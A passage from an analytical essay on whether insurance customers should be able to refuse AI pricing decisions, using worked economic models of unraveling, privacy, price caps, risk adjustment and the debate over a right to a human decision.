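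These formulas hold as long as v exceeds k by no more than $500. Above that, everyone refuses.

| Value of refusing (v) | Handling cost (k) | Expected claims of those who refuse | Share who refuse | Their premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $900 to $1,000 | 10% | $950 |
| $200 | $0 | $600 to $1,000 | 40% | $800 |
| $200 | $100 | $800 to $1,000 | 20% | $1,000 |
| $200 | $200 or more | None | 0% | None |

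When v is $50, nine in ten customers accept an AI decision that each would pay $50 to avoid, even though handling their refusals would cost the insurer nothing. If handling does have a cost, k, each extra dollar of it raises the premium for those who refuse by $2, because the insurer passes on the dollar and some of the customers who are cheaper to insure then stop refusing. Once k is as large as v, nobody refuses. The driver's extra $100 could therefore be the first of several increases.

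Her insurer charged her $25 because it was suspicious of her, whereas the insurer in the model charges customers who refuse what they cost on average. A more generous insurer could not keep their premium at $500 for long, because with v at $200, 70% of customers would refuse at that price and the insurer would lose an average of $150 on each who did.

Refusing AI pricing costs the most for customers with the lowest expected claims and stays affordable for those with the highest. If an insurer charges $800 to anyone who refuses and charges everyone else their expected claims, a customer with expected claims of $1,000 saves $200 by refusing, while one with expected claims of $100 pays $700 more.

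In most of these cases some customers keep refusing, whereas Akerlof's market disappeared completely. Hendren (2020) notes in his lecture slides, *Adverse Selection*, that complete unraveling of Akerlof's kind requires a pool that includes arbitrarily high risks, although transaction costs can relax this condition. In the model, expected claims stop at $1,000, so people at the top of that range who value refusal can keep refusing unless the handling cost makes them stop too.

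The model also assumes that everyone values refusal equally. Suppose instead that 10% of customers would refuse at any price and have the same spread of expected claims as everyone else, while the other 90% value refusal at $50. With no handling cost, the premium for refusing is about $756 instead of $950, and 36% of customers refuse instead of 10%. The committed group lowers the average expected claims of those who refuse, and the lower premium attracts more people with high expected claims. But it is hard to imagine 10% of drivers being this committed, because the most careful of them would pay over $700 extra on principle in a market where the average customer costs $500 to insure.

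### Whether customers know what they cost

Low-cost customers can leave first only if they know they are low-cost. An insurer can let them know by quoting both prices. Where customers have only a right to human review after the decision, as is mostly the case in Britain, they have already seen the model's price. With an opt-out right, they have to guess unless they get an automated quote from a rival.

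The unraveling slows considerably when customers can only guess their expected claims. Suppose their guesses range only from $250 to $750 and are right on average. With v at $200 and no handling cost, 80% of customers refuse instead of 40%, and they pay $550 instead of $800. A strict opt-out right therefore keeps a customer's file out of the model and also keeps her from learning how much she could save by accepting.

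Some evidence suggests that customers don't sort themselves by risk as neatly as economists assume. Cawley and Philipson (1996), in *An Empirical Examination of Information Barriers to Trade in Insurance*, used data on people's actual risk of death, their own estimates of it, and the price and amount of their life insurance. Several findings were hard to reconcile with the standard theory, in which customers know their risk better than insurers do and buy accordingly. This is only indirect evidence about refusal, because choosing how much life insurance to buy is different from choosing whether a person or an AI sets the price.

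AI may let insurers estimate a customer's risk better than the customer can. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models a customer who knows whether his habits are disciplined or indulgent. Neither he nor the insurer can observe whether he is physically vulnerable to disease, but only the insurer has population data showing how often each kind of habit goes with vulnerability.

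For example, suppose expected claims are $100 for disciplined people who are not vulnerable and $800 for those who are, and $200 and $900 for indulgent people. If half of each group is vulnerable, disciplined people cost $450 on average and indulgent people cost $550. But perhaps people with sick relatives take better care of themselves, so that three-quarters of disciplined people are vulnerable and only a quarter of indulgent people are. Disciplined people then cost $625 on average and indulgent people $375. So a customer who knows only his own habits can't tell whether he is a good risk.

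This disrupts the first step of the unraveling. A disciplined customer may accept the model hoping for a low price and get a high one, while an indulgent customer may refuse even though he would have liked the price the model gave him. Refusal is then weaker evidence of high claims, so the premium for refusing need not rise as far.

Customers are not necessarily better off for it. The insurer in the model is a monopoly, and Brunnermeier and colleagues find that it profits by controlling what customers learn. Within one range of correlations between habits and risk, it offers everyone the same full cover so that its contracts don't reveal the correlation. Outside that range, it reveals the correlation and sells different contracts to different people. If customers believe whatever it tells them, it misleads them about the correlation and sells generous cover at a high price to the people least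 likely to claim. Competition from insurers without the same data reduces this advantage.

Their model does not include a right to refuse. If it did, customers would have to decide whether to refuse without knowing whether the AI price was likely to favour them, while the insurer would have a much better idea.

### What an underwriter can still see

Peppet wrote about people who withhold data. The driver who asked for an underwriter withheld nothing, and the argument is weaker in her case.

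If an underwriter reads a driver's record and prices it as accurately as the model would, she pays her own expected claims plus the handling cost, k. She then refuses whenever v is greater than k, whatever other drivers do, so the pool of people who refuse doesn't unravel. Even if the underwriter's prices reflect only half of the gap between each customer's expected claims and the average for everyone who refuses, the share who refuse doubles when there is no handling cost, to 20% when v is $50 and 80% when v is $200.

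For people who object only to software making the decision, market pricing will make refusal unaffordable only if human underwriters are much worse than models at telling customers apart. That gap may grow as insurers collect more data. An underwriter can read a page of past accidents but not a year of second-by-second braking records. If the only usable summary of those records is a model's score, the underwriter must either ignore the records or rely on the score. A driver who refused AI pricing gains little if the underwriter relies on the score.

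Unraveling also requires an easy and credible way for careful drivers to prove that they are careful. Posner, as Peppet quotes him, made an exception for signals that are easy to fake and for disclosure that is burdensome for reasons other than the wish to hide something. AI pricing removes most of the burden, because a customer who does nothing has usually accepted it. Its errors are a bigger obstacle to unraveling. If the model overcharges some careful people, such as migraine patients whose prescriptions look like a sign of a mood disorder, they have good reason to refuse. Their presence also lowers the average cost of insuring the people who refuse.

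### Whether insurers treat refusal as bad news

Outside insurance, unraveling has often stopped partway. Peppet describes a study of American salad dressings from before the law required nutrition labels. Low-fat dressings consistently carried labels, but fattier ones did not. Shoppers could guess that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, but they could not tell the fattiest dressings from the moderately fatty ones.

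Another study he describes followed roughly 3,000 applicants after some American colleges stopped requiring scores from the SAT, an admissions test. The applicants with the highest scores submitted them. African American and female applicants were more likely to withhold scores, even reasonably good ones. The researchers suggested that many in these groups considered the test unfair and had developed a norm against submitting scores.

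Peppet doubts that it will be as easy to hide information from insurers as from shoppers. Insurers are practised at drawing conclusions from silence, and they know that a driver knows how fast she drives. The insurer in the worked example can add up last year's claims from the people who refused, so it doesn't need to infer anything from their silence. But it needs enough of those claims to calculate a reliable average, and it may not have enough if few people refuse.

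A norm like the one among the SAT applicants could do more to keep refusal affordable, because if many people refused AI pricing on principle, plenty of careful drivers would be among them. Peppet thinks norms seldom protect information that people can sell, and careful drivers can trade theirs for a discount. His examples are from before 2012 and mostly concern other markets, so drivers' responses to monitoring are a better test.

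The pessimistic view also assumes that insurers may charge what they like. Peppet thought privacy could survive because the law could limit how firms use information. He expected little from bans on asking questions. If an employer may not ask applicants whether they plan to have children, those who don't will say so, and the employer will draw conclusions about the rest. Banning applicants from volunteering such information would prevent this, but he thought a broad ban would violate Americans' right to free speech.

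He preferred classification bans, such as the 2008 federal law that stops health insurers from using genetic information. If a similar ban covered refusal of AI decisions, insurers could not charge the people who refuse a premium based on that group's average cost, and someone else would have to pay the difference.

### How other people's data weaken a refusal

In the worked example, refusing is worth the same to a customer no matter how many other people accept. This is unrealistic if she refuses to keep information from the insurer, because the insurer can learn about her from similar people who accept.

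*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models an online platform that buys data from its users. In the simplest example, two users are so alike that data about either reveal almost everything about the other. One doesn't much mind selling her data. Once she does, the other has almost no privacy left to protect, so he will sell his data for next to nothing, even if he values his privacy highly. His data in turn reveal hers, so the platform can buy both sets for almost nothing.

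Their equations show how quickly the protection shrinks. Set the platform's uncertainty about a person at 1 before anyone shares data, and let L be the part that other people's data remove. With as much random noise in each person's data as there is variation between people, her own refusal preserves

(1 − L)² ÷ (2 − L)

Her refusal preserves half of the original uncertainty if nobody else shares their data (L = 0), but only about 3% if other people's data have already removed 80% of that uncertainty.

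Acemoglu and colleagues find that the market works badly when people who care a lot about privacy resemble people who don't. Some of those who care withhold their data and lose privacy anyway, while others give up and sell it. In an example with two communities of ten people, closing the data market can leave people and the platform better off in total even when the correlation between the communities is fairly weak.

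A car insurer can learn about drivers who refuse tracking in much the same way. It can use data from drivers who accept to learn how age, car and address relate to hard braking, then estimate how hard a driver who refuses brakes. The estimate would not show that she brakes more gently than other people of her age on her street. How much her refusal still protects her therefore depends on how well age, car and address predict individual driving, which a theoretical model can't determine.

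The effect on the worked example can be large. Suppose there is no handling cost and v = $200, half for privacy and half for having a person decide. The privacy half shrinks in proportion to the share of customers who accept, so the share who refuse ends at 25% instead of 40%, and they pay $875 instead of $800. If the whole $200 is for privacy, everyone eventually accepts.

Better predictions can also make refusal cheaper. An insurer with good proxies doesn't have to charge everyone who refuses the same premium. It might offer a careful driver a price close to her own expected claims, as a skilled underwriter would. Refusal could therefore remain affordable while hiding very little from the insurer.

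A limit on premiums would not restore the lost privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that more competition between platforms wouldn't either, because it doesn't correct the oversharing and may make it worse. They propose an intermediary that would alter each person's data to remove what it reveals about other people before the platform receives it. Insurers would probably resist this, because they set prices by using some customers' records to predict other customers' claims.

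## The view that the right holds if the law also limits the price

Unraveling depends on insurers being free to charge people who refuse automated decisions the average cost of insuring them, and a law could forbid this. Consumer organisations and others who want insurance to keep spreading risks widely argue that a right to refuse needs a second rule limiting the price of refusal.

If the law limits the price of refusing, other customers pay whatever the person who refuses does not. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) separates three parts of an insurer's prices. Classification puts customers into classes, aggregation sets one benchmark price for each class, and transfers move what customers pay away from those benchmarks. A limit on the price of refusing works through transfers. The insurer may still know what people who refuse cost as a group, but it can't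 charge them the full amount.

### A guarantee of service without a limit on price

BEUC's *The Use of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2020) warns of a "privacy premium", an excessive price difference between customers who share data and customers who don't. It cites two insurers as signs that voluntary monitoring could become compulsory. AIG called for a law to make telematics compulsory for Irish drivers under 25, and John Hancock, an American life insurer, announced it would no longer offer policies without digital fitness tracking. BEUC's *EIOPA Discussion Paper on Open Insurance* (2021), a reply to the EU's insurance supervisor, backs the principle that people should be able to stop sharing data without penalty.

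Two EU drafts would have stopped firms from turning away people who refuse to share their data, but not from charging them more. The proposed Financial Data Access Regulation (FiDA) would have let customers pass their savings, pension and insurance data to other firms. The text adopted by the European Parliament (2024) said that firms could not deny consumers a financial product solely because they withheld permission to access their data. The Council of the EU's 2024 draft had a similar clause. Neither clause mentions price, so an insurer could have complied while charging twice the usual premium. BEUC's *Open Finance* (2025) welcomed both clauses and asked for binding limits on the data that insurers use in pricing.

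The clauses will probably never take effect. *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission plans to withdraw the whole proposal. Banks and insurers welcomed the decision as a cut in bureaucracy, according to *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026).

Existing EU insurance law does not set the price limit that this view requires. As EIOPA's chair, Hielkema (2024) wrote in *Data as a driver of inclusion in insurance* that EU insurance regulation does not define how widely insurers must share risks.

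### Four rules on price

The driver's extra $100 consisted of $50 for the underwriter's time, $25 for the higher average claims of people who refuse, and $25 for suspicion. Four possible rules treat these amounts differently.

A ban on any price difference would give her the same $250 premium as her neighbour. If one customer in a hundred refuses and the suspicion is unfounded, spreading the other $75 adds only 75 cents to each premium. But the rule needs a comparison price. Her neighbour's price works here because the model and the underwriter read the same record. If the model instead used a year of braking data, nobody could know what it would have charged her without letting it score her, so the law would have to name a substitute, such as the average price for drivers with the same ordinary record.

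A handling-cost rule would let the insurer charge her only the $50 for the underwriter. BETTER FINANCE (2022), a European federation of people who use financial services, takes the compatible position that premiums should reflect actuarial tariffs, administration and service costs. The French mutual insurer MACIF made a related point about solidarity in EIOPA's *Resolution of comments table* (2023). French law requires mutuals to treat members with the same risk equally, and MACIF says this rules out different premiums for people with similar risks and service costs. That test would allow the $50 but not the $25 for suspicion. The $25 for higher claims is harder to judge, because people who refuse cost more as a group but this driver may be as safe as her neighbour.

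A cap limits the size of a surcharge, whatever the reason for it. The German government's Data Ethics Commission (2019) recommended that prices based on personalised and non-personalised risk assessments differ by no more than certain percentages. BEUC adopted the idea, but neither body chose a percentage. With a 10% cap, the driver would pay at most $275 and wouldn't have to argue about which part of the surcharge was justified.

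Pooling limits prices the most. Everyone must buy cover, all customers pay the same or nearly the same price, and insurers whose customers are cheaper to insure compensate insurers whose customers are more expensive. The Swiss research programme NFP 75 describes solidarity as the foundation of compulsory social insurance, such as health cover, and risk fairness as the guiding principle of voluntary private insurance. Compulsory car insurance from a private company falls between the two.

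### What strict price equality does to AI pricing

The 75-cent estimate was based on the assumption that few people refuse. The model from the previous section can be used to test whether refusal stays rare once it costs nothing extra. Customers' expected claims are again spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. Nobody minds AI pricing (v = $0) and handling a refusal is free (k = $0), so customers choose the lower price.

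The law now caps the price for anyone who refuses at the overall average, $500. Customers who accept pay their own expected claims plus an equal share of any shortfall.

At first there is no shortfall, so only customers with expected claims above $500 refuse. They cost $750 on average and pay $500, so the insurer loses $250 on each. Half the market has refused, so each customer in the other half must pay an extra $250 to cover the loss. A customer with expected claims of $300 now faces an AI price of $550 and refuses too, as does everyone else with expected claims above $250.

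| Round | Who refuses | Share who refuse | Their average expected claims | Extra charge for each customer who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone above $500 | 50% | $750 | $250 |
| 2 | Everyone above $250 | 75% | $625 | $375 |
| 3 | Everyone above $125 | 87.5% | $562.50 | $437.50 |
| End | Everyone | 100% | $500 | Nobody accepts |

The cut-off halves each time until everyone refuses and pays $500. High-cost customers leave the group that accepts, and the extra charge drives out the rest. This differs from the case without price limits, where low-cost customers left the group that refused.

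Strict price equality therefore amounts to community rating for the whole market. AI pricing is still legal, but nobody has a reason to accept it. A customer with expected claims of $900 pays $400 less than she would under AI pricing, and one with expected claims of $100 pays $400 more. People who support a right to refuse may not have intended that transfer.

The result would be less extreme if insurers could still use ordinary facts about people who refuse, such as age and past accidents. Prices would then be equal only among customers with the same ordinary record. The market would return to roughly the prices it had before AI, and careful 50-year-olds wouldn't have to pay the same price as teenagers. Fewer people would also refuse if doing so were a nuisance. If customers would pay $50 to avoid it, those with expected claims below $100 would keep accepting.

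### What a surcharge changes

A $50 handling charge has the same effect as a $50 nuisance. If the customer pays the $50 it costs to handle a refusal, refusing costs $550, and the 10% of customers with expected claims below $100 stay with the model.

A cap allows part of the surcharge to pay for claims. In the capped cases in the table below, handling is again free, and the cap limits how far the premium for refusing may exceed the $500 average.

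| Rule | Premium for refusing | Share who refuse | Extra charge for each customer who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price difference | $500 | 100% | Nobody accepts |
| Handling cost of $50 | $550 | 90% | $450 |
| Cap of 10% | $550 | 68% | $234 |
| Cap of 20% | $600 | 55% | $153 |
| Cap of 50% | $750 | 29% | $43 |

The handling charge and the 10% cap lead to the same premium but different shares, because the extra $50 pays an underwriter under the charge and reduces the shortfall under the cap.

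A cap of this kind mostly helps customers with high expected claims. With a 20% cap, someone with expected claims of $100 pays about $253 a year if she accepts an AI decision and $600 if she refuses, and few people would pay the extra $347.

The German commission's wording could also support a stricter cap that limits the gap for each individual. If no customer may pay more than 20% extra for refusing, the cheapest AI price can't be much below the price of refusing. All premiums in the market then end up within 20% of one another, which is close to community rating again. In this model, careful customers can afford to refuse only if the law also removes most of the discount they would get for accepting.

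### Compulsory cover and risk adjustment

The example of strict equality assumed that the rule binds every insurer. If one insurer were exempt, it could offer low-cost customers their AI price without the extra charge, and the other insurers would soon have no low-cost customers left to cover the shortfall.

It also assumed that customers who refuse are spread evenly among insurers. Suppose that after the first round they make up 60% of one insurer's customers and 40% of another's. The first insurer must charge an extra $375 to each customer who accepts, while the second must charge only $167 extra. Customers who accept will switch to the second insurer, although it may be no better run.

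Finally, nobody dropped their cover. A customer with expected claims of $100 might prefer no insurance to a $500 policy, and if enough customers like her leave, a death spiral can begin. Compulsory cover prevents this, at least for the minimum the law requires. Drivers can still drop optional cover, such as insurance against damage to their own cars.

Risk adjustment is a system, usually run by a regulator, that transfers money from insurers whose customers have lower expected claims to insurers whose customers have higher ones. Suppose two insurers of equal size both charge $500, but expected claims average $400 per customer at the first and $600 at the second. The regulator transfers $100 per customer from the first to the second. Both then face an average cost of $500, so neither gains by attracting healthier or more careful people.

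The regulator normally bases the payments on predicted claims, which it estimates from facts such as age, sex and medical diagnoses. An insurer that was reimbursed for its actual claims would have little reason to control costs. American regulators use this type of risk adjustment for individual health insurance.

Predicting claims is awkward when customers have refused to let software assess them. A regulator's formula for predicting those claims would also be software, although it would affect payments between insurers and not the customer's premium. A simpler design would base the payments only on whether a customer refused. If people who refuse average $20 more in claims across the market, each insurer could receive $20 for every such customer. If one in a hundred customers refused, a levy of 20 cents per customer would pay for this. The regulator would need only the total claims for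 each group, but insurers could still profit by attracting those who refuse but have lower claims.

### Whether it matters if low-risk customers leave

Insurers object that low-risk people will not stay in a pool that overcharges them. Insurance Europe (2025), the industry's European federation, argued in a consultation on EU consumer law that new rules must respect risk-based underwriting. It also says pricing by risk can draw more low-risk people into the pool.

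Guy Thomas, an actuary at the University of Kent, accepts that some people will leave but questions whether the result is bad. Because insurance exists to compensate losses, he measures the share of a population's expected losses that insurance covers, which he calls loss coverage. A high-risk person who buys a policy adds more to loss coverage than a low-risk person does.

*Loss Coverage in Insurance Markets* (Hao, Tapadar and Thomas, 2015) gives an example with 1,000 people. 800 have a 1% chance of a loss and 200 have a 4% chance, so each group expects eight losses a year. All losses are the same size. In the first case, prices match risk and half of each group buys insurance. The other two cases show what could happen if insurers must charge everyone the same price.

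| Pricing | Premium per $100 of cover | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Expected losses insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on risk | $1 or $4 | 400 | 100 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| One price, moderate adverse selection | $2 | 300 | 150 | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| One price, severe adverse selection | $2.15 | 200 | 125 | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In the moderate case, the market loses 50 customers overall, but insurance pays for more losses because 50 more high-risk people have cover. In the severe case, so many low-risk people leave that the extra high-risk buyers do not make up for them.

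Which case applies depends on how strongly people react to price. Economists measure this with elasticity, which is 1 if a 1% rise in price reduces the number of buyers by about 1%. Hao and colleagues prove that, if elasticity is the same for everyone and at every price, a single price raises loss coverage when elasticity is below 1 and lowers it when above 1.

The possible gain is smaller than the example suggests. Under the same assumption, the greatest proportional gain is

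½ × (r^¼ + r^−¼) − 1

where r is how many times riskier the high-risk group is. With r = 4 this is about 6%, which would raise loss coverage from 50% to 53%. The example reaches 56% because its high-risk buyers react more strongly to price than its low-risk buyers do. In the severe case it is the other way round.

The loss coverage argument for a price rule on refusal matters most where people can choose how much insurance to buy, as with life insurance. The University of Kent's *Loss coverage* page lists limits on big data among the restrictions the argument could justify. Where everyone must buy the same cover, loss coverage is already complete, and a price rule changes only who pays.

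Low-risk people may also be less likely to leave than textbooks suggest. In *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, Thomas reviewed empirical studies and found that adverse selection is often hard to observe. Asher (2019) reviewed Thomas's later book in *Guy Thomas' Loss Coverage*, urging actuaries and economists to listen to Thomas and suggesting *A History of Exaggeration* as an alternative title.

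Even the choice of pricing model can affect who leaves. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) compared several fairness-adjusted models with one that ignored the sensitive trait. On two datasets, the versions built on generalized linear models tended to attract low-risk customers, while those built on XGBoost, a machine-learning method, tended to attract high-risk ones despite predicting claims more accurately. The comparison used prices and past claims, so it can't show how many customers would switch.

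Loss coverage leaves out another drawback of limiting the price, because Hao and colleagues assume that insurance does not change people's risk. Hielkema argues that telematics and similar devices can reduce risk and make some uninsurable people insurable. If a price rule removes the reward for accepting a monitor, some of those people may lose their chance of cover, and monitoring may prevent fewer accidents.

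### Proxies, marketing and slow service

An insurer barred from charging more for refusal can look for a proxy. BEUC reports that Britain's financial regulator found that insurers based prices partly on where people shop, their media habits and which web browser they use. People who block tracking in their browsers may also be more likely to refuse AI pricing. If so, an insurer could charge them more without recording who refused.

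BEUC would require a clear causal link between the data and the insured risk. Choosing a particular browser and refusing AI decisions would both fail this test, because neither causes crashes. The test might also exclude some facts that predict claims for reasons nobody has established, and insurers could reasonably object to losing those.

Insurers may find it easier to avoid people who refuse AI decisions than to overcharge them. In the first round of the equality example, such a customer pays $500 and costs $750 on average, so her insurer would prefer her to go elsewhere. It could hide the request for an underwriter behind several menus, take three weeks to answer it, or advertise only in an app that sets prices automatically. None of this breaks a rule on price, but the delay would still make it harder for her to refuse, especially if she needs the car insured by Monday.

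Risk adjustment is the only one of these measures that reduces the insurer's financial motive to avoid her. If the insurer receives $250 for taking her on, it has no financial reason to lose her application. If the payment covers her claims but not the cost of the underwriter, the insurer still has some reason to avoid her, so the regulator would have to include both.

### What each rule asks of a supervisor

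To enforce a ban on price differences, a supervisor could send insurers pairs of applications that are identical except that one asks for a human decision. This would expose an open surcharge, but not one based on a proxy such as the applicant's browser, which would be the same in both applications. To detect proxies, the supervisor needs to know which factors the insurer uses to set the price. Belgium offers a partial model. According to BEUC, insurers there must publish the criteria they use to accept and price customers for six types of insurance, and explain them without jargon. The Belgian regulator tests whether the criteria are objective, and the law allows some of them to be banned.

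A handling-cost rule requires audits, but an insurer can report its costs accurately and still charge a high fee, because the cost of each refusal depends on how many people refuse. An underwriter who costs $80,000 a year and reads 2,000 files costs $40 per file. If only 200 people ask for her, the cost rises to $400 per file. The supervisor would do better to set a standard fee based on a reasonable workload and have the insurer bear any cost above it.

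A price cap works only if insurers must also offer a traditional policy. Otherwise an insurer can avoid the cap by withdrawing that policy, which leaves the supervisor with no price to compare. A cap looks simpler because comparing prices is all the supervisor has to do, and BEUC wants supervisors to monitor the gap between traditional policies and those that rely on personalised risk assessments. Because insurers could withdraw the traditional policies, BEUC also wants consumers to keep access to policies that don't rely on intrusive data. The law would have to define such a policy in enough detail to stop insurers from removing most of its cover.

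Pooling requires the most work from the supervisor, which must enforce compulsory cover, collect claims data from every insurer and move money between them each year. It must also keep correcting the formula as insurers learn which customers it overpays for. Many countries already have such a system for health insurance, but a government that wanted one for car insurance would generally have to build it from scratch.

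## The view that people who refuse should pay the difference

Under the 20% cap in the previous section, each customer who accepted AI pricing paid an extra $153 to cover people who had refused. Some people think this is unfair. They think the driver should be allowed a human underwriter but should pay what that choice costs.

### Whether actuarial fairness supports the surcharge

Critics of actuarial fairness, the principle that premiums should match expected claims, often object that people can't choose their sex or their genes. But a driver who refuses AI decisions has made a choice, and charging her for that is easier to justify than charging her for a trait she was born with.

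The principle that people should bear the costs they cause supports some of her extra $100 better than the rest. It applies to the $50 for the underwriter, even though that charge has nothing to do with claims.

The $25 for higher average claims is more difficult, because her expected claims depend on which facts the insurer counts. Drivers with her record cost $180 on average, and those who also refuse cost $200. She belongs to both groups, and actuarial fairness doesn't determine which average to use.

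No claims data supports the last $25, which the insurer adds for suspicion. An insurer that took actuarial fairness seriously would drop it and charge her $325.

Supporters of a surcharge also worry about who pays if the people who refuse don't. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 customers refuse, and each costs the insurer $75 more. Spreading that $7,500 over the other 900 adds $8.33 to each premium. If the people who refuse are mostly well-paid professionals who dislike surveillance, cleaners on the minimum wage are helping to pay for the professionals' underwriters. The transfer could also run the other way, because people with high expected claims gain most from refusing under a price limit, and many of them may be poor. We would need data on who refuses to know which is more common.

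### Whether free refusals waste money

A fee also discourages requests that cost more than they are worth. Suppose 100 drivers would ask for an underwriter if it were free. Sixty would pay up to $10 and forty up to $80, while each request costs the insurer $50. If asking is free, the insurer spends $5,000 on something the drivers value at $3,800. If the insurer charges $50, only the forty ask, and it spends $2,000 on something they value at $3,200.

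This calculation measures how much people care about refusing by how much they would pay. A driver with $30 left at the end of the month might offer only $10 even if refusing matters a great deal to her, while a rich driver with a mild preference might offer $80. The fee would then save money by limiting the right to people who can afford it. The insurer could waive the fee for low-income drivers, as many courts do with filing fees, but it would have to check their incomes.

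A price difference can also reward people for accepting a monitor and driving more gently. This argument is weak when a driver refuses only AI pricing, because having a person read her file won't make her drive any worse.

### Whether people need a human decision

It is harder to ask other customers to pay for human decisions if those decisions are no better than an AI's. Governments mostly assume human decisions are worth having. According to *The right to human decision*, political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of the right.

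The law professor Aziz Huq disagrees. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four justifications for the right in government decisions on matters such as welfare or bail, and finds that none supports a general right.

The first is accuracy. Huq thinks that when both people and machine learning software can do a task, the software will often make fewer mistakes. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a very effective tool for predicting which water pipes were defective. The people who took over found far fewer defective pipes. Software may also make more mistakes about some racial groups than others, but Huq argues that going back to people who make more mistakes overall doesn't solve this.

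People may also want to take part in a decision about them, even if it doesn't change the result. Huq doubts that this interest is strong enough to support a right. He also doubts the third justification, that the state owes everyone an individual judgment, partly because human officials don't always have evidence about the individual either. The fourth concerns the power that software gives to large organisations. He shares this worry but doubts that scattered individuals can correct the imbalance by using a right.

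Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. If the driver had this right, she could challenge the insurer's model, and a correction would benefit everyone whose premium it sets. Huq wrote about the state, so applying his argument to a private insurer extends it. Still, he thinks machines are best suited to frequent predictions with plenty of past data, and insurance pricing is that kind of task.

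In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, goes further and argues that people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans. Organisations would have a duty to use it, and the law would sometimes forbid human intervention. She points to aviation, where planes may fly as little as 1,000 feet above one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

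Lobel thinks lawmakers judge AI by its absolute risks and forget to compare it with the people it would replace. Her examples include Article 22 of the GDPR and California's ban on telematics, which applies even to drivers who would volunteer. She also cites experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide.

Compared with Lobel's proposal, a surcharge is moderate, because the driver can still get her underwriter. Lobel would sometimes remove the human option altogether.

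### Errors in a person's own case

Huq and Lobel rely mainly on average performance, which is little comfort to someone who gets a wrong decision. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

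Suppose software decides 100 applications and gets five wrong, while human staff would have got eight wrong. Replacing the software with people would add three errors. But if the applicants in the five wrong cases ask for human review and the reviewer corrects four of them, only one error remains. Software with human review is then more accurate than software or staff alone, as long as reviewers don't also overturn many correct decisions.

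This example supports human review much better than an opt-out right. A person opts out before there is any error to correct, and in the example doing so raises her chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 8%. Huq's point about accuracy is therefore a good reply to someone who wants to opt out for the sake of accuracy, but not to Catherine Taylor.

Accuracy may also be the wrong test. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the assumption that machines must be an improvement because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This argument is persuasive when an official decides whether a family gets a home, but less so when an underwriter decides whether a clean driving record is worth $250 or $260.

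### How sharing data can make sellers compete

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2020) presents a model in which control over data can lower the price for everyone, including people who keep some of it private. The argument about unraveling assumed instead that a right to withhold data hurts the people who use that right.

Put into dollars, their main example has two shops at opposite ends of a two-mile street. Each mile of travel costs a customer $10 in time and trouble, and supplying the product costs the shops nothing. If the shops don't know where customers live, both charge $20. A customer who lives a quarter of a mile from the east shop pays $22.50 in all, including $2.50 for the journey.

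Now suppose customers can prove where they live and can choose which shop to tell. This customer tells only the west shop, which cuts its price to zero because she will be hard to win. Even then, buying there would cost her $17.50 in travel.

The east shop can guess from her silence that she lives nearby, but it doesn't know how near. It also knows that the west shop will now charge customers like her nothing. It therefore sets a single price of $10, which keeps every customer within half a mile. She pays $12.50 in all, $10 less than before.

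Customers nearer the middle tell both shops. Someone three-quarters of a mile from the east shop is charged $5 there and also pays $12.50 in total, down from $27.50. Every customer on the street gains, and the shops lose.

Unlike the shops, which learn about customers' preferences and spend the same to serve each one, an insurer learns about expected claims, which are most of its costs. If a driver proves that her expected claims are $800, no rival will offer her cover for $200. If she proves that they are $100, she pays less, but the drivers left in the pool pay more.

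Their result could still apply to the insurer's profit margin. Insurers have charged customers who never compare quotes more than those who compare them every year. In 2022, Britain's financial regulator stopped home and car insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. A driver who could prove she was ready to switch might get a better offer. But the margin was only $12.50 of the $250 premium in the first section, so even if competition eliminated it, the saving would not make up for the driver's $100 surcharge.

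Ali and colleagues also find that customers need finer control over what they reveal when there is only one seller. Suppose customers value a product at anything from $0 to $1,000. A monopolist charges $500, and half of them buy. If customers can only reveal everything or nothing, none of them gains, because a customer who reveals her exact value pays that amount.

If customers can reveal a range, those who value the product at between $250 and $500 can prove it and pay $250. Those who value it at between $125 and $250 pay $125, and so on. Customers who value it above $500 pay the same as before. Everyone buys, the average price falls to $333, and the seller's profit rises. Customers therefore gain less from a simple choice between tracking and no tracking than from being able to prove one fact at a time.

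### When anonymous customers pay more

A newer model shows how voluntary sharing can raise the price for people who don't share. Liu, Lu and Wang (2026), in *The Source of Data Value*, study an online marketplace that offers customer data to two competing sellers. Customers can stay anonymous and pay a standard price, or share their data, lose some privacy, and get a personal price. Unlike customers on the two-mile street, they can't choose which seller sees their data.

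Their formulas give the following results when the product is worth $80, a poor match with a seller can reduce that value by up to $100, and sharing data costs a customer $6 in lost privacy. A customer's gain is what the purchase is worth to her, minus the price and any loss of privacy.

| Rule | Anonymous price | Share of customers who share data | Share who buy | Average gain per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
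| No data | $40 | 0% | 80% | $16.00 |
| Voluntary sharing | $54 | 48% | 100% | $12.52 |
| Voluntary sharing, anonymous price capped at $40 | $40 | 34% | 100% | $20.78 |

Customers who like both sellers about equally share their data, because the sellers compete hard for them. Most of those who stay anonymous strongly prefer one seller, so both sellers raise the anonymous price. More people buy, but customers as a group are worse off than if the sellers had no data.

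Some customers who share are worse off too. They pay up to $48, which is less than the anonymous price of $54 but more than the $40 everyone paid before. A customer who sees only today's two prices would think she had received a discount.

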